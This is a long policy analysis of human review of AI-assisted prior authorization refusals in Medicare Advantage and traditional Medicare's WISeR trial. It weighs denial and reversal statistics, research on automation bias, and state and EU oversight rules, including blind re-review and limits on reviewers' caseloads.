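The denial rate can rise even if patients receive no more refusals. Some insurers stopped requiring approval for certain services, and UnitedHealth exempted some providers altogether. If a plan receives 1,000 requests and refuses 64, its denial rate is 6.4%. If it then stops requiring approval for services that accounted for 169 of those requests, all of which it always approved, it still refuses 64, but out of 831, so its rate rises to 7.7%.

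This explains at most part of the increase. KFF found that requests per enrollee fell only slightly, from 1.8 to 1.7. Multiplying these figures by the refusal rates gives about 11.5 refusals per 100 enrollees in 2023 and 13 in 2024, so patients faced more refusals.

The new rules may still have prevented some refusals, because we do not know how many there would have been without them. The 2023 CMS rule required plans to consider each patient's record, but it also limited what they could use prior authorization for and made them follow traditional Medicare's coverage criteria. Even if refusals had fallen, it would have been hard to attribute the drop to individual review.

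Traditional Medicare, the government-run alternative to these plans, is a poor comparison group. It required prior authorization for only a few services, such as some outpatient procedures and non-emergency ambulance rides. Its refusal rate fell from 28.8% in fiscal year 2023 to 22.9% in 2024, but the number of reviews grew by about 60%, so the mix of requests may have changed.

Figures for particular services are more useful. MedCity News (2026) reports the refusal rates that the inspector general found for June 2024 at the three companies the Senate staff had investigated. The table compares them with the rates for 2022.

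| Insurer | Rehabilitation, 2022 | Rehabilitation, June 2024 | Long-term hospital, 2022 | Long-term hospital, June 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnitedHealth | 71.4% | 66% | 83.7% | 71% |
| Humana | 51.3% | 54% | 61.4% | 72% |
| CVS | 48.1% | 51% | 72.5% | 80% |

UnitedHealth refused a smaller share of requests than before, while Humana and CVS refused a larger share. Humana's denial rate for nursing facilities rose from 6.3% to 13.5%, according to *Blumenthal & Hawley Press Medicare Advantage Insurers About Refusal of Care*, a 2026 release from Senator Richard Blumenthal's office. A single month of data may not represent a year, and the 2024 rules were only six months old. But all three companies had to follow the same rules, and there is no sign of a general fall in denials.

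The differences between companies also suggest that the rules leave insurers considerable discretion. The 19 companies that HHS OIG examined refused between 0.4% and 23% of requests for nursing facility care. For-profit plans refused 13% of these requests and nonprofit plans 8%, according to *New OIG Findings Underscore Barriers to SNF Care in Medicare Advantage* by LeadingAge, an association of care providers that had asked for the investigation. The companies' patients may have differed, but financial incentives could explain some of the gap.

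Insurers refused 40% of requests for a period of skilled care for people who already lived in nursing homes, compared with 11% for everyone else. Some insurers argued that residents could return to their nursing home and receive occasional skilled nursing or outpatient therapy there. Others suggested that severe conditions, such as cognitive impairment, might prevent residents from taking part in daily therapy. Either reason could be correct for a particular resident, but reviewers who assumed it of residents in general would be breaking the duty to consider the individual. The refusal rates cannot show whether reviewers did this.

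Insurers dispute what the inspector general's figures mean. AHIP, their trade association, told Healthcare Dive that many refusals result from mistakes in doctors' paperwork and that post-acute care varies widely in cost and quality. The investigators accepted that they could not tell from their data which refusals were inappropriate. LeadingAge reports that they plan to examine a sample of case files, which could help identify them.

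The industry also considers the figures out of date. The Better Medicare Alliance, which supports Medicare Advantage, says insurers have since dropped about 6.5 million prior authorizations across all their business, including more than 15% of those in Medicare Advantage. KFF wrote in July 2026 that the lack of detailed data made it hard to tell whether insurers' 2025 pledges had led to meaningful change.

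A rule that CMS finalized in 2024 requires insurers to disclose more about prior authorization from 2026, but CMS decided not to require a breakdown by service, according to the Senate subcommittee. An insurer's published total could therefore stay flat even if its refusals of nursing care multiplied, as UnitedHealthcare's did between 2019 and 2022. CMS began a pilot in 2026 to collect data by service and expects to extend it to all plans in 2027. KFF does not expect those data to be available for several years.

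The argument that the cost of review deters refusals of cheap services also remains untested, because the figures for all services combine cheap and expensive ones, and the detailed figures cover only some of the most expensive care.

A refusal can harm a patient even if the insurer later reverses it. KFF reports that refusals of post-acute care delayed that care by five to six days on average. For nursing facilities, 17% of appeals took ten days or more. Many enrollees pay part of the cost of each extra day in hospital.

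None of these figures covers refusals to continue a stay, like Ms Keller's. Nursing facilities typically submit two to four further requests per stay, according to LeadingAge. Blumenthal and Senator Josh Hawley asked the three largest insurers to report by 28 July 2026 how many notices ending nursing coverage they had issued each year since 2023, how long patients had stayed before receiving one, and how many won an appeal only to receive another notice. The answers could show whether stays became longer after CMS required plans to reassess patients, and whether UnitedHealth repeatedly refused patients who had won appeals, as the *Lokken* plaintiffs allege.

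### Why reversals do not give an error rate

The *Lokken* complaint alleges that nH Predict has a 90% error rate, on the grounds that patients who appealed won more than 90% of the time. But patients who appeal are not a random sample of those denied coverage.

Suppose an insurer refuses 1,000 requests, patients appeal 100 of the refusals, and the insurer reverses 80. This 80% reversal rate is consistent with anywhere from 8% to 98% of all the refusals being wrong. The low figure assumes that the 900 refusals patients did not appeal were all right, so only the 80 reversed ones were wrong. The high figure assumes that those 900 were all wrong too, which brings the total to 980.

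Recent Medicare Advantage figures leave similarly wide ranges. The table assumes that insurers decided every appeal correctly.

| Service refused | Share appealed | Share of appeals reversed | Smallest possible error rate | Largest possible error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All services, 2024 | 11.5% | 80.7% | 9% | 98% |
| Nursing facility, June 2024 | 18% | 95% | 17% | 99% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation, June 2024 | 31% | 43% | 13% | 82% |
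| Long-term care hospital, June 2024 | 36% | 36% | 13% | 77% |

The reversal rate for nursing facilities is more than twice the rate for rehabilitation, but the smallest possible error rates differ by only four percentage points. The range of possible error rates is narrower for long-term care hospitals because more patients appealed, which does not necessarily mean that insurers made better decisions.

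The reversal rate on appeal can greatly overstate how often insurers wrongly refuse requests. Insurers reversed more than 80% of the refusals that people appealed in 2019, according to KFF, but the inspector general's experts judged only 13% of a sample of that year's prior authorization refusals to be mistakes. The inspector general calculated that, if the sample was typical, insurers wrongly refused about 85,000 requests that year.

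The range for nH Predict is even wider. The *Lokken* plaintiffs also allege that only about 0.2% of patients appeal. By their figures, 20 of every 10,000 refused patients would appeal and 18 would win, so the share of wrong refusals could be anywhere from 0.18% to 99.98%.

The alleged 90% also does not measure the tool's accuracy, because patients appeal against the refusal, not the prediction. If Ms Keller's plan refused her on day 17 and she won her appeal, the prediction might have been wrong by one day or by 20. A test of the tool would have to compare its predictions with the time patients actually needed, as judged by clinicians who had not seen the predictions.

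A reversal does not always mean that the refusal was wrong. An insurer may reverse a refusal because documents arrived late, or to avoid the next stage, where a loss before the independent reviewers can lower the plan's star rating, the quality score that Medicare publishes to help people choose a plan. Humana warned staff about this risk in an undated presentation that the Senate subcommittee obtained. Similarly, an insurer that upholds its own refusal may be repeating a mistake.

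Insurers could also predict which denials patients are likely to appeal. In December 2022, UnitedHealthcare employees discussed using machine learning to identify cases that might lead to an appeal. They said the aim was to make the correct decision early. But an insurer that took more care only with those cases could lower the share of appealed denials it reverses without treating other patients any better. Across all Medicare Advantage insurers, that share changed little, from 83.2% in 2022, according to KFF, to 80.7% in 2024.

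### The WISeR trial in traditional Medicare

On 1 January 2026, CMS began a trial of AI-assisted prior authorization in traditional Medicare, called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model. The trial operates in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington, and CMS plans to run it until 2031. It covers 13 services that the Trump administration considers prone to fraud or misuse, including steroid injections for back pain (Tahir, 2026, *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays*).

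A private technology company handles the requests in each state. CMS requires a human clinician to review every refusal, but it pays the companies from the money that refusals save. Hanson reports in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* that the Government Accountability Office, the federal audit agency, found that CMS bases the companies' pay on requests that "did not result in a paid claim". The companies can receive up to 20% of the savings, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that sued CMS for records of the trial.

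CMS has two safeguards besides clinician review. A company loses its payment for a denial if the patient wins on appeal, and it earns less if its decisions are late or inaccurate. But a low quality score reduces payments by only 5 to 10%, according to records reported by EFF.

Suppose a company refuses a $5,000 procedure and earns the full 20% of the price, or $1,000. A 10% reduction for poor quality leaves it $900. If a careful review costs $37.50, as in the earlier example, the company still gains $862.50.

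Losing payment when an appeal succeeds may not change this much either. In traditional Medicare's older prior authorization programmes, patients and providers appealed 6.4% of refusals in 2022 and won 28.7% of those appeals. If the rates were the same under WISeR, companies would lose their payment for fewer than two in every 100 refusals.

EFF's lawsuit has forced CMS to release more than 1,000 pages, including contracts, internal status reports and complaints from doctors. CMS says publicly that companies should answer requests within 72 hours, but in the first months the companies missed that deadline for a significant number of requests. One request went unanswered for 83 days. Virtix, the company responsible for Washington, refused more requests than it approved in the first three months.

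The number of refusals is uncertain. EFF counts more than 20,000 by two companies in the first three months. Terzo (2026), in *His Back Injection Entered Original Medicare’s New AI Review*, also cites the released records but gives 5,944 for two companies over three months. When House Democrats wrote to CMS, the agency had not published comprehensive data that might resolve the discrepancy, according to Becker's Payer Issues' *31 House Democrats press CMS on Medicare prior authorization pilot*.

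A count of refusals would also leave out patients whose care was delayed. Tahir describes Bill Curry, a 65-year-old cattle farmer in Oklahoma who used to drive two and a half hours each way every quarter for a spinal injection. In February, he made the trip and learned that he now needed approval first. He received the injection about a month later, after ten hours on the road in total. In Ohio, doctors complained that some patients had waited more than six weeks for a decision.

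Hanson reports that between January and March, CMS wrote to four of the six companies about backlogs, missing paperwork and refusal patterns it questioned. EFF reports that CMS required Virtix to submit a corrective action plan, but Virtix told Healthcare Dive in June that it had not received one. The letters show that an agency can question refusals within weeks if it collects the necessary data, but they do not show that the companies' decisions improved.

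EFF released the letters with a second set of records in October. Cohen and Guariglia argue in *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment* (2026) that the records show a need for stronger legal limits on automated decisions by government. CMS says that clinicians determine every recommendation not to pay and that WISeR does not change what Medicare covers (The Dispute Index, *EFF challenges Medicare's WISeR safeguards; CMS cites clinician review*, 2026). This may be true, but it does not establish how much of each file the clinicians read or how often they reject the software's recommendation.

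WISeR is not designed to measure the effect of human review. Researchers can compare the six states with the rest of the country, but that would measure the combined effect of prior authorization, AI, the payment scheme and human review. CMS could at least measure the software's influence on reviewers by randomly hiding its recommendations from some of them.

Even comparisons between the six states need care. About a month before the launch, Innovaccer, the company responsible for Ohio, told CMS that it would approve every request until its software was ready. A low refusal rate in Ohio in January would therefore not be evidence of how carefully clinicians reviewed the requests.

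### What followed when courts ordered individual assessment

Courts had ordered officials to assess people individually long before these disputes about AI. In *Fox v. Bowen*, a 1986 case about nursing-facility patients in Connecticut, Medicare's contractors were refusing physical therapy based on informal rules of thumb, without regard to the particular patient's condition. A federal court held that they had to assess each patient's need for therapy.

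The ruling did not end such shortcuts elsewhere in Medicare. In 2011, patients brought *Jimmo v. Sebelius*, alleging that Medicare's contractors routinely refused skilled care to people who were not expected to improve. Under Medicare's existing regulations, a patient's potential to recover was not the deciding factor. If Ms Keller had stopped making progress at ten metres, a reviewer using this shortcut would have ended her care, even if she needed skilled treatment to avoid getting worse.

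CMS settled the case in 2013, agreeing to revise its manual, run an education campaign for contractors and care providers, and offer some patients a new review of their claims. In 2016, the court found that the campaign was inadequate, and the following year it ordered CMS to do more, including publishing a statement that disavowed the shortcut. The settlement changed the official instructions and gave some patients another chance at coverage, but the need for a second order suggests that practice changed more slowly. Neither *Fox* nor *Jimmo* seems to have produced a count of refusals before and after.

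*Velesaca v. Decker* includes figures for a software change, but not for the court's remedy. The case concerned people whom Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) arrested in the New York area. Officers had to decide whether each person could be released until an immigration hearing, and a risk assessment tool gave them a recommendation. In 2017, ICE changed the tool so that it could no longer recommend release, though officers could still override it.

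The New York Civil Liberties Union, which helped to bring the case, calculated that ICE released about 47% of the people whom the tool classed as low risk between 2013 and June 2017, and about 3% from then until September 2019. Throughout both periods, officers had a legal duty to consider each person and the power to override the tool. But the government adopted a harsher detention policy in 2017, and officers may have been following it rather than deferring to the software.

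In 2020, a federal judge found that ICE was probably operating an unlawful policy of refusing release to almost everyone, and ordered it to make individual decisions. The order did not require ICE to release a set share of the people it arrested. The union's figures end before the order, so they cannot show whether releases recovered. The Covid-19 pandemic was also changing who ICE arrested and detained, which would make any later change in releases hard to attribute to the order.

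## Can a requirement be written so that review matters?

A duty to decide each case individually, whether a judge or a legislature imposes it, usually leaves the organization free to choose how its reviewers work. Lawmakers could instead specify when a reviewer sees the software's recommendation, how many cases the reviewer handles, what the reviewer writes down and who checks the results. Schwarcz doubts that rules can regulate how a reviewer thinks, but some of these rules would not need to, because they change incentives or measure results.

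### Judging before seeing the recommendation

In the earlier example, Ms Keller's reviewer would have estimated 24 days from the chart alone, but said 19 after seeing the software's 17. A rule could require reviewers to record their own judgment before the software displays its prediction.

Utah's new law comes close to ensuring that review matters. *States Continue Efforts to Regulate AI in Healthcare*, a law firm's survey (Silverboard, Barrera and Ryan, 2026), reports that from January 2027 professionals must base refusals on independent medical judgment that AI recommendations do not dictate. But as the survey describes it, the law does not control when the reviewer sees the AI's recommendation, so a reviewer could read it first and still claim to have judged independently.

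*To Trust or to Think* (2021) tested this idea and two similar ones. The researchers showed 199 people online photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI, which identified the right ingredient 75% of the time, suggested replacements. In some rounds participants saw its advice immediately. In others they saw it only after making an initial decision, waiting 30 seconds or clicking a button.

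When the AI was wrong, participants who saw its advice immediately chose the same wrong ingredient 64% of the time. With one of the three devices, the rate was 48%, a modest effect of 0.36 standard deviations. People with no AI still did much better on these questions, finding the right ingredient 49% of the time, compared with 27% for people using the devices and 8% for those who saw the advice immediately.

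Across all the questions, though, participants found the right ingredient about as often with the devices (57%) as without them (56%), so they presumably rejected more good advice as well as more bad advice. That trade could suit patients, because wrongly overriding a refusal means they get extra care. But the participants were members of the public choosing food, and the 48% combines all three devices, so it does not show the effect of deciding first on its own.

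At the $150 an hour used earlier, a 30-second wait would cost an insurer $1.25 per file. It would add half an hour a day for a reviewer with 60 files. Forming a real judgment before seeing the algorithm's recommendation takes much longer, because the reviewer has to read the chart. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) found that people worked faster when they saw the AI's advice before deciding than when they saw it afterwards. Reviewers may also dislike these steps. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes that people often find the most effective forcing functions frustrating or cumbersome.

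A hurried reviewer could comply by typing "unclear" and then adopting the software's answer. An insurer could also have the software give reasons against the reviewer's answer. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024), people decided first, and the AI then explained why its choice was better than theirs. These people relied on bad advice about as much as those who received an ordinary explanation without deciding first.

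*Does More Advice Help?* (2024) reports three randomized experiments in which people who always saw a second opinion beside the AI's advice followed bad advice less often but also rejected good advice more often. Letting people choose when to ask for a colleague's opinion sometimes avoided the increase in rejected good advice.

Even so, a recorded first judgment would let a regulator see how often reviewers changed their minds after seeing the prediction, which ordinary override logs don't show. If reviewers first wanted to extend care for 100 patients and then refused it for 80 of them after seeing the prediction, the software's influence would be obvious. The rule would have to stop insurers from deleting the first judgment.

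### Written reasons and time to read

A requirement to give reasons is meant to prevent refusals too vague for a patient to dispute. Iowa's law, in force since July 2026, requires insurers to name the criteria they relied on when they refuse a request, according to RISE Health. Indiana has a stricter rule on a narrower question, barring insurers from using AI as the sole basis for downcoding a claim (paying for a cheaper service than the one billed) unless a professional has reviewed the patient's medical record.

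It matters how detailed the reasons for a decision must be. The Colorado Department of Law's draft *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (August 2026) rejected "internal standards or policies" as a reason for an unfavourable decision, but accepted a statement that the decision was based on the person's "health condition information". A refusal that told Ms Keller only this would give her physiotherapist nothing to correct. A stronger rule would require the insurer to cite a dated entry in her record and explain why it shows that she no longer needs daily care. Generative AI can write that explanation too, so an insurer could still comply without anyone reading the record.

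Who has to write the reasons may matter as much as what the reasons contain. Agencies often demand paperwork only from staff who disagree with the software, as the Polish job centres did. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* lists written justification and a supervisor's approval for overrides among the practices that still need testing. An insurance law could instead require reasons for every refusal and none for an approval, which would make it easier for a reviewer to disagree with a proposed refusal than to confirm it.

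Reviewers also need time. In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), a study of people assessing pathology images, average reliance on the AI's advice rose from 0.49 to 0.55 under time pressure, on a scale where 1 means complete agreement. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs* found no significant increase in over-reliance when people saw the advice first and had less time. The evidence on moderate time pressure is mixed, but neither study tested a pace close to 1.2 seconds per case.

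Silverboard and colleagues mention no minimum review time or caseload limit in the 2026 insurance laws. A physician could easily evade a 15-minute minimum by opening the file and answering email. A limit of 32 refusals per physician per day would allow an average of 15 minutes for each in an eight-hour day, but it would also remove the insurer's reward for speed, because a physician who reached the limit early could not refuse anyone else until the next day. The insurer could still assign the physician other work for the rest of the day, so the limit would stop mass refusals more reliably than it would ensure careful reading.

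### Pay and discipline

A reviewer who has time, reads the chart and disagrees with the software may still keep quiet if disagreeing means losing a bonus or a job. Colorado's new law on automated decisions requires a reviewer to have the authority to override, but that authority does not protect reviewers from being punished for using it. A law could prohibit employers from basing pay or discipline on whether reviewers agree with the software.

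Such a ban would cover the 1% target that the *Lokken* plaintiffs allege at UnitedHealth. But an insurer could replace that target with one for average length of stay. If the software predicts an average stay of 17 days and managers set a target of 17, staff face much the same pressure, even though the target doesn't refer to the software.

A broader ban could cover targets for refusals, spending and length of stay. Insurers would reasonably reply that they must control costs and dismiss poor reviewers. They could identify poor reviewers by checking whether independent clinicians agree with their decisions.

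### Checks from outside

Several states now require insurers to publish or report figures on their coverage decisions. Utah insurers will have to post their approval and denial statistics from January 2027. Washington insurers must report how many prior authorization requests they denied with the help of AI. Since June 2026, Maryland insurers have had to report their adverse decisions every quarter, including the type of service and whether they used AI or other software. The state's insurance commissioner may investigate a significant increase in these decisions.

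Maryland's breakdown by service is especially useful because an overall rate can hide a sharp rise in refusals of one kind of care, as UnitedHealthcare's did. KFF struggled to learn much from insurers' published prior authorization data because it lacked such a breakdown, according to *5 states reforming prior authorization in 2026* (Becker's Payer Issues).

These reports count refusals. Override rates would reveal more about reviewers, but an insurer could manipulate them. Suppose software recommends 300 refusals and reviewers override ten, a rate of 3%. If the insurer adjusts the software to recommend 100 more refusals that are obviously wrong, and reviewers override all of them, the rate rises to 27.5% without helping any of the original 300 patients. An insurer can also lower its published reversal rate by upholding more of its own refusals on appeal.

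Inspectors could check whether the figures are meaningful. Washington's commissioner can audit insurers' practices, and Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, has proposed letting a state body inspect insurers' algorithms, as KFF Health News reports. Alabama instead requires insurers to certify each year that their AI does not rely on group data sets, does not discriminate and is periodically checked for accuracy. An insurer can sign that certificate even if its reviewers never open a patient's chart. Inspecting the algorithm would not be enough either, because a lawful model can still influence reviewers who are too busy to disagree with it.

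Blind re-review would test the decisions themselves. Independent clinicians would read a random sample of files without knowing what the software recommended or what the insurer decided.

Suppose an insurer issues 10,000 refusals a year and clinicians reread 200 of them. At 15 minutes each, this costs $7,500. If they find 26 mistakes, the same 13% rate that the inspector general's experts found, the true rate is probably between 8% and 18%, or 800 to 1,800 wrongly refused requests. CMS could use this estimate as the number of affected patients in its penalty formula, though it might need new legal authority to base a fine on an estimate.

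An insurer that ran its own re-review could choose easy cases, hire sympathetic clinicians or leave the nursing notes out of the files. The regulator should therefore draw the sample and get the records from the hospital or nursing facility. It should also include some approvals, so that the clinicians cannot assume every file was a refusal. Blind re-review is the hardest of these features to satisfy with paperwork alone, because its result does not depend on how the original reviewer appeared to decide.

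### Software that may approve but not refuse

The common rule that software may approve a request but not refuse it prevents automatic bulk refusals while keeping easy approvals fast. States define the professional's role differently. Georgia's law, which takes effect in January 2027, lets AI take part in decisions but forbids refusals without a licensed provider's "review and approval". A provider who approves the software's refusals in batches might argue that doing so meets this requirement. Utah requires independent judgment, which is harder to reconcile with batch approval.

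An insurer can also keep care from a patient without refusing it. Suppose the software cannot refuse Ms Keller's admission to the nursing facility. Instead, it sends the hospital a request for more physiotherapy notes, and then another for an assessment of her home. Each request takes two days to answer. On the fourth day the hospital needs the bed, and her family takes her home. No clinician has reviewed her case, and the insurer has no refusal to report.

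Some laws cover delays as well as denials. California's Physicians Make Decisions Act restricts the use of AI as the sole means to "deny, delay, or modify" care, according to the Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Briefing Book 2026* (2026). Washington has a similar rule, and Iowa's covers decisions to deny, delay or downgrade a request. But an insurer could say that a missing document caused the delay. If the document never arrives, the insurer may refuse the request as incomplete, often without needing a clinician to review it.

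Some requests for records are justified, because a reviewer cannot consider a chart that the hospital has not sent. A law could distinguish these from unnecessary requests by allowing the insurer only one request for records, requiring a clinician to confirm that each document is needed, and treating a missed deadline as an approval. Utah's law sets maximum decision times. The delays in the WISeR trial suggest that a deadline with a weak penalty may do little.

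### Colorado's appeal right and the EU AI Act

Colorado and the EU have both written more detailed duties of human oversight, but they apply at different points.

| | Colorado's right to human review | Article 14 of the EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| When it applies | After an unfavourable decision, if the person asks | While the developer designs the system and people use it |
| What it requires | A trained reviewer who considers the primary evidence and does not default to the output | A system that people can understand, monitor, disregard and override |
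| Health insurers' refusals | Largely exempt | Not expressly on the list of high-risk uses |
| Start date | 1 January 2027 | 2 December 2027 for listed high-risk uses |

Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189*, signed in May 2026, replaces an earlier AI law that never took effect. It applies when software "materially influences" a decision about jobs, housing, loans or other services, even if a person makes the decision. Anyone reviewing such a decision must have enough information to understand the software's limitations and the main factors behind its output. If a landlord rejected a tenant because software attributed someone else's eviction to her, the reviewer would have to look at available evidence such as the court record.

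However, the organization must offer this review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", so the landlord might say that another tenant has already signed the lease. The law also covers insurance decisions, but it treats insurers subject to an existing Colorado law on algorithms and discrimination as already compliant. It exempts organizations covered by the federal health privacy law, including health plans, except in employment decisions, so Ms Keller could not use it.

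Draft rules would make the review stricter. The August draft would have barred the reviewer from using automated decision-making technology to help with the review, according to MultiState's *Colorado Releases Draft Regulations for AI Law and Chatbot Safety Act*. It also called for an independent reviewer where feasible, as the law firm Seyfarth explains.

A second draft, in October, would presume that software influenced a decision if the decision-maker saw its output about the person and reached a matching result. The organization could rebut the presumption by showing that the decision-maker had independently reviewed substantial information. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objects on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that the presumption penalizes accuracy, because a careful reviewer will often agree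 with a good tool. The objection is fair for any single decision, but an organization could protect itself by having reviewers record their judgment before they see the output, and a good rule should encourage this practice.

Crenshaw also argues that the statute requires only a trained reviewer with authority to override, and that the draft goes beyond this. But the statute also requires the reviewer to consider primary evidence and not to default to the software's output.

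Only Colorado's attorney general can enforce these rights. Organizations generally get 60 days to correct a violation, unless it was knowing or repeated. The legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the law's first fiscal year, assuming it would need 0.4 of an extra employee. On 20 November 2026, Zweifel-Keegan still expected the law to start on 1 January (*A view from DC*, 2026). A lawsuit by the AI company xAI could delay it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

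Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, but it doesn't give the affected person a right to a second decision. Overseers must be able to interpret the output, stay aware of automation bias and decide not to follow the system. A developer could satisfy much of this with clear instructions and an override button, but how often overseers use the button depends on their employer. Another article requires organizations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

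The EU has postponed these duties for listed high-risk uses until 2 December 2027, as Cuatrecasas reports in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The amending regulation came into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The listed uses include credit scoring, and risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance. Taylor Wessing's *The Digital Omnibus changes to the AI Act* notes that some listed systems can be exempt from the high-risk rules if they only do preparatory work for a human decision. This exemption does not cover systems that profile people, so a tool that predicted an individual patient's recovery probably would not qualify.

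### Proving that oversight works before using the tool

Green thinks better design can improve oversight but doubts it can remove the main problem, which is that agencies adopt algorithms because they predict better than staff, and then ask the same staff to catch the algorithms' mistakes. Training reduces automation bias but doesn't eliminate it. Green would therefore require an agency to justify the combination of algorithm and human oversight, in two stages, before using it.

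In the first, the agency writes a report on whether the algorithm should be used in the decision at all. Some uses would be prohibited however accurate the algorithm was. For the rest, the answer depends on how trustworthy the algorithm is and how much individual discretion the decision needs. A reliable algorithm could make most decisions that need little discretion. If the algorithm is unreliable and the decision needs a lot of discretion, people should decide alone. In cases between these, people would decide alone unless tests showed that the algorithm helped them.

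The tests would begin with members of the public in a laboratory, then move to the professionals who would use the tool. The agency would also have to plan how to monitor its staff afterwards, because people's use of an algorithm can change over time. In the second stage, the agency would publish the report, and the public or an elected body would decide whether to approve the tool. Green models this stage on Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's approval before they use surveillance technology.

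Suppose Ms Keller's plan had to pass such a test. The plan could give the same 1,000 past cases to two similar groups of reviewers, one working without the software and one seeing its predictions. If independent clinicians judged that the group without the software had ended care too early for 60 patients and the group with it for 90, the plan could not use the software in this way, even though a physician had made every decision. The Medicare rules do not require such a test, and Green wrote in 2021 that none of the 41 policies in the survey did either.

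Green's proposal is for government, and insurers have no city council to approve their tools. CMS or a state commissioner could do so instead, but would need the staff. An insurer could also pass the test with unhurried reviewers and then triple their caseload, so the approval would have to specify working conditions. A result for one version of the software may not hold for the next. Still, Grimon and Mills's trial in child protection shows that an agency can test people and software together on real cases.

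### Would stricter review raise premiums?

Insurers say that rules like these take resources away from patients. Dan Jones of the Alliance of Community Health Plans, which represents some nonprofit insurers, told KFF Health News that complying with a patchwork of laws leaves less time for getting patients the right care. Crenshaw complains that Colorado has not published an estimate of what its rules would cost businesses.

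Reading files costs fairly little. Medicare Advantage plans issued about 13 refusals per 100 enrollees in 2024. At $37.50 for a 15-minute review, reviewing every refusal costs about $4.90 per enrollee per year, or $9.75 if reviewers read two files for every refusal they issue. Insurers already pay for some of that time.

Careful review could raise a plan's costs by approving more care. If it turned 13% of those refusals into approvals, at an invented average of $1,000 each, it would add about $17 per enrollee per year. But the plan already owed that care. The cost objection is stronger if cautious reviewers also approve care that patients do not need, since other members would then pay for it without anyone's health improving. Blind re-review of some approvals would show how often this happened.

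Stricter review need not slow the approvals that software already makes, but it could slow decisions on disputed requests, especially if insurers cannot find enough reviewers. A patient waiting in hospital might prefer a quick refusal to a careful one ten days later, so a rule that limits caseloads should also set deadlines. Insurers might find it simpler to stop requiring approval for cheap services, which would make care faster.

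### Federal pressure on state rules

President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 that threatens states with lawsuits and the loss of some federal funding if their AI laws are "excessive". Carmel Shachar, a health policy scholar at Harvard Law School, told KFF Health News that the order may be unconstitutional, because the power to preempt state law generally belongs to Congress. Congress had twice considered barring states from regulating AI and declined. By June 2026, neither Congress nor a court had preempted the state laws, according to a guide by the compliance vendor GLACIS (2026).

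The threat could still influence the laws states write, as the National Health Law Program warns. The most exposed provisions are those that regulate the software itself, such as inspections of algorithms, reports on AI-assisted denials and rules on when a reviewer may see a prediction.

States could write most of the other requirements without mentioning AI. A limit on refusals per physician, a ban on bonuses for refusing care, a duty to cite the patient's record and blind re-review of a random sample would apply equally to an insurer that used no software. A federal law against state AI regulation would therefore be harder to apply to them. Like other state insurance rules, though, they would not cover Ms Keller's plan.
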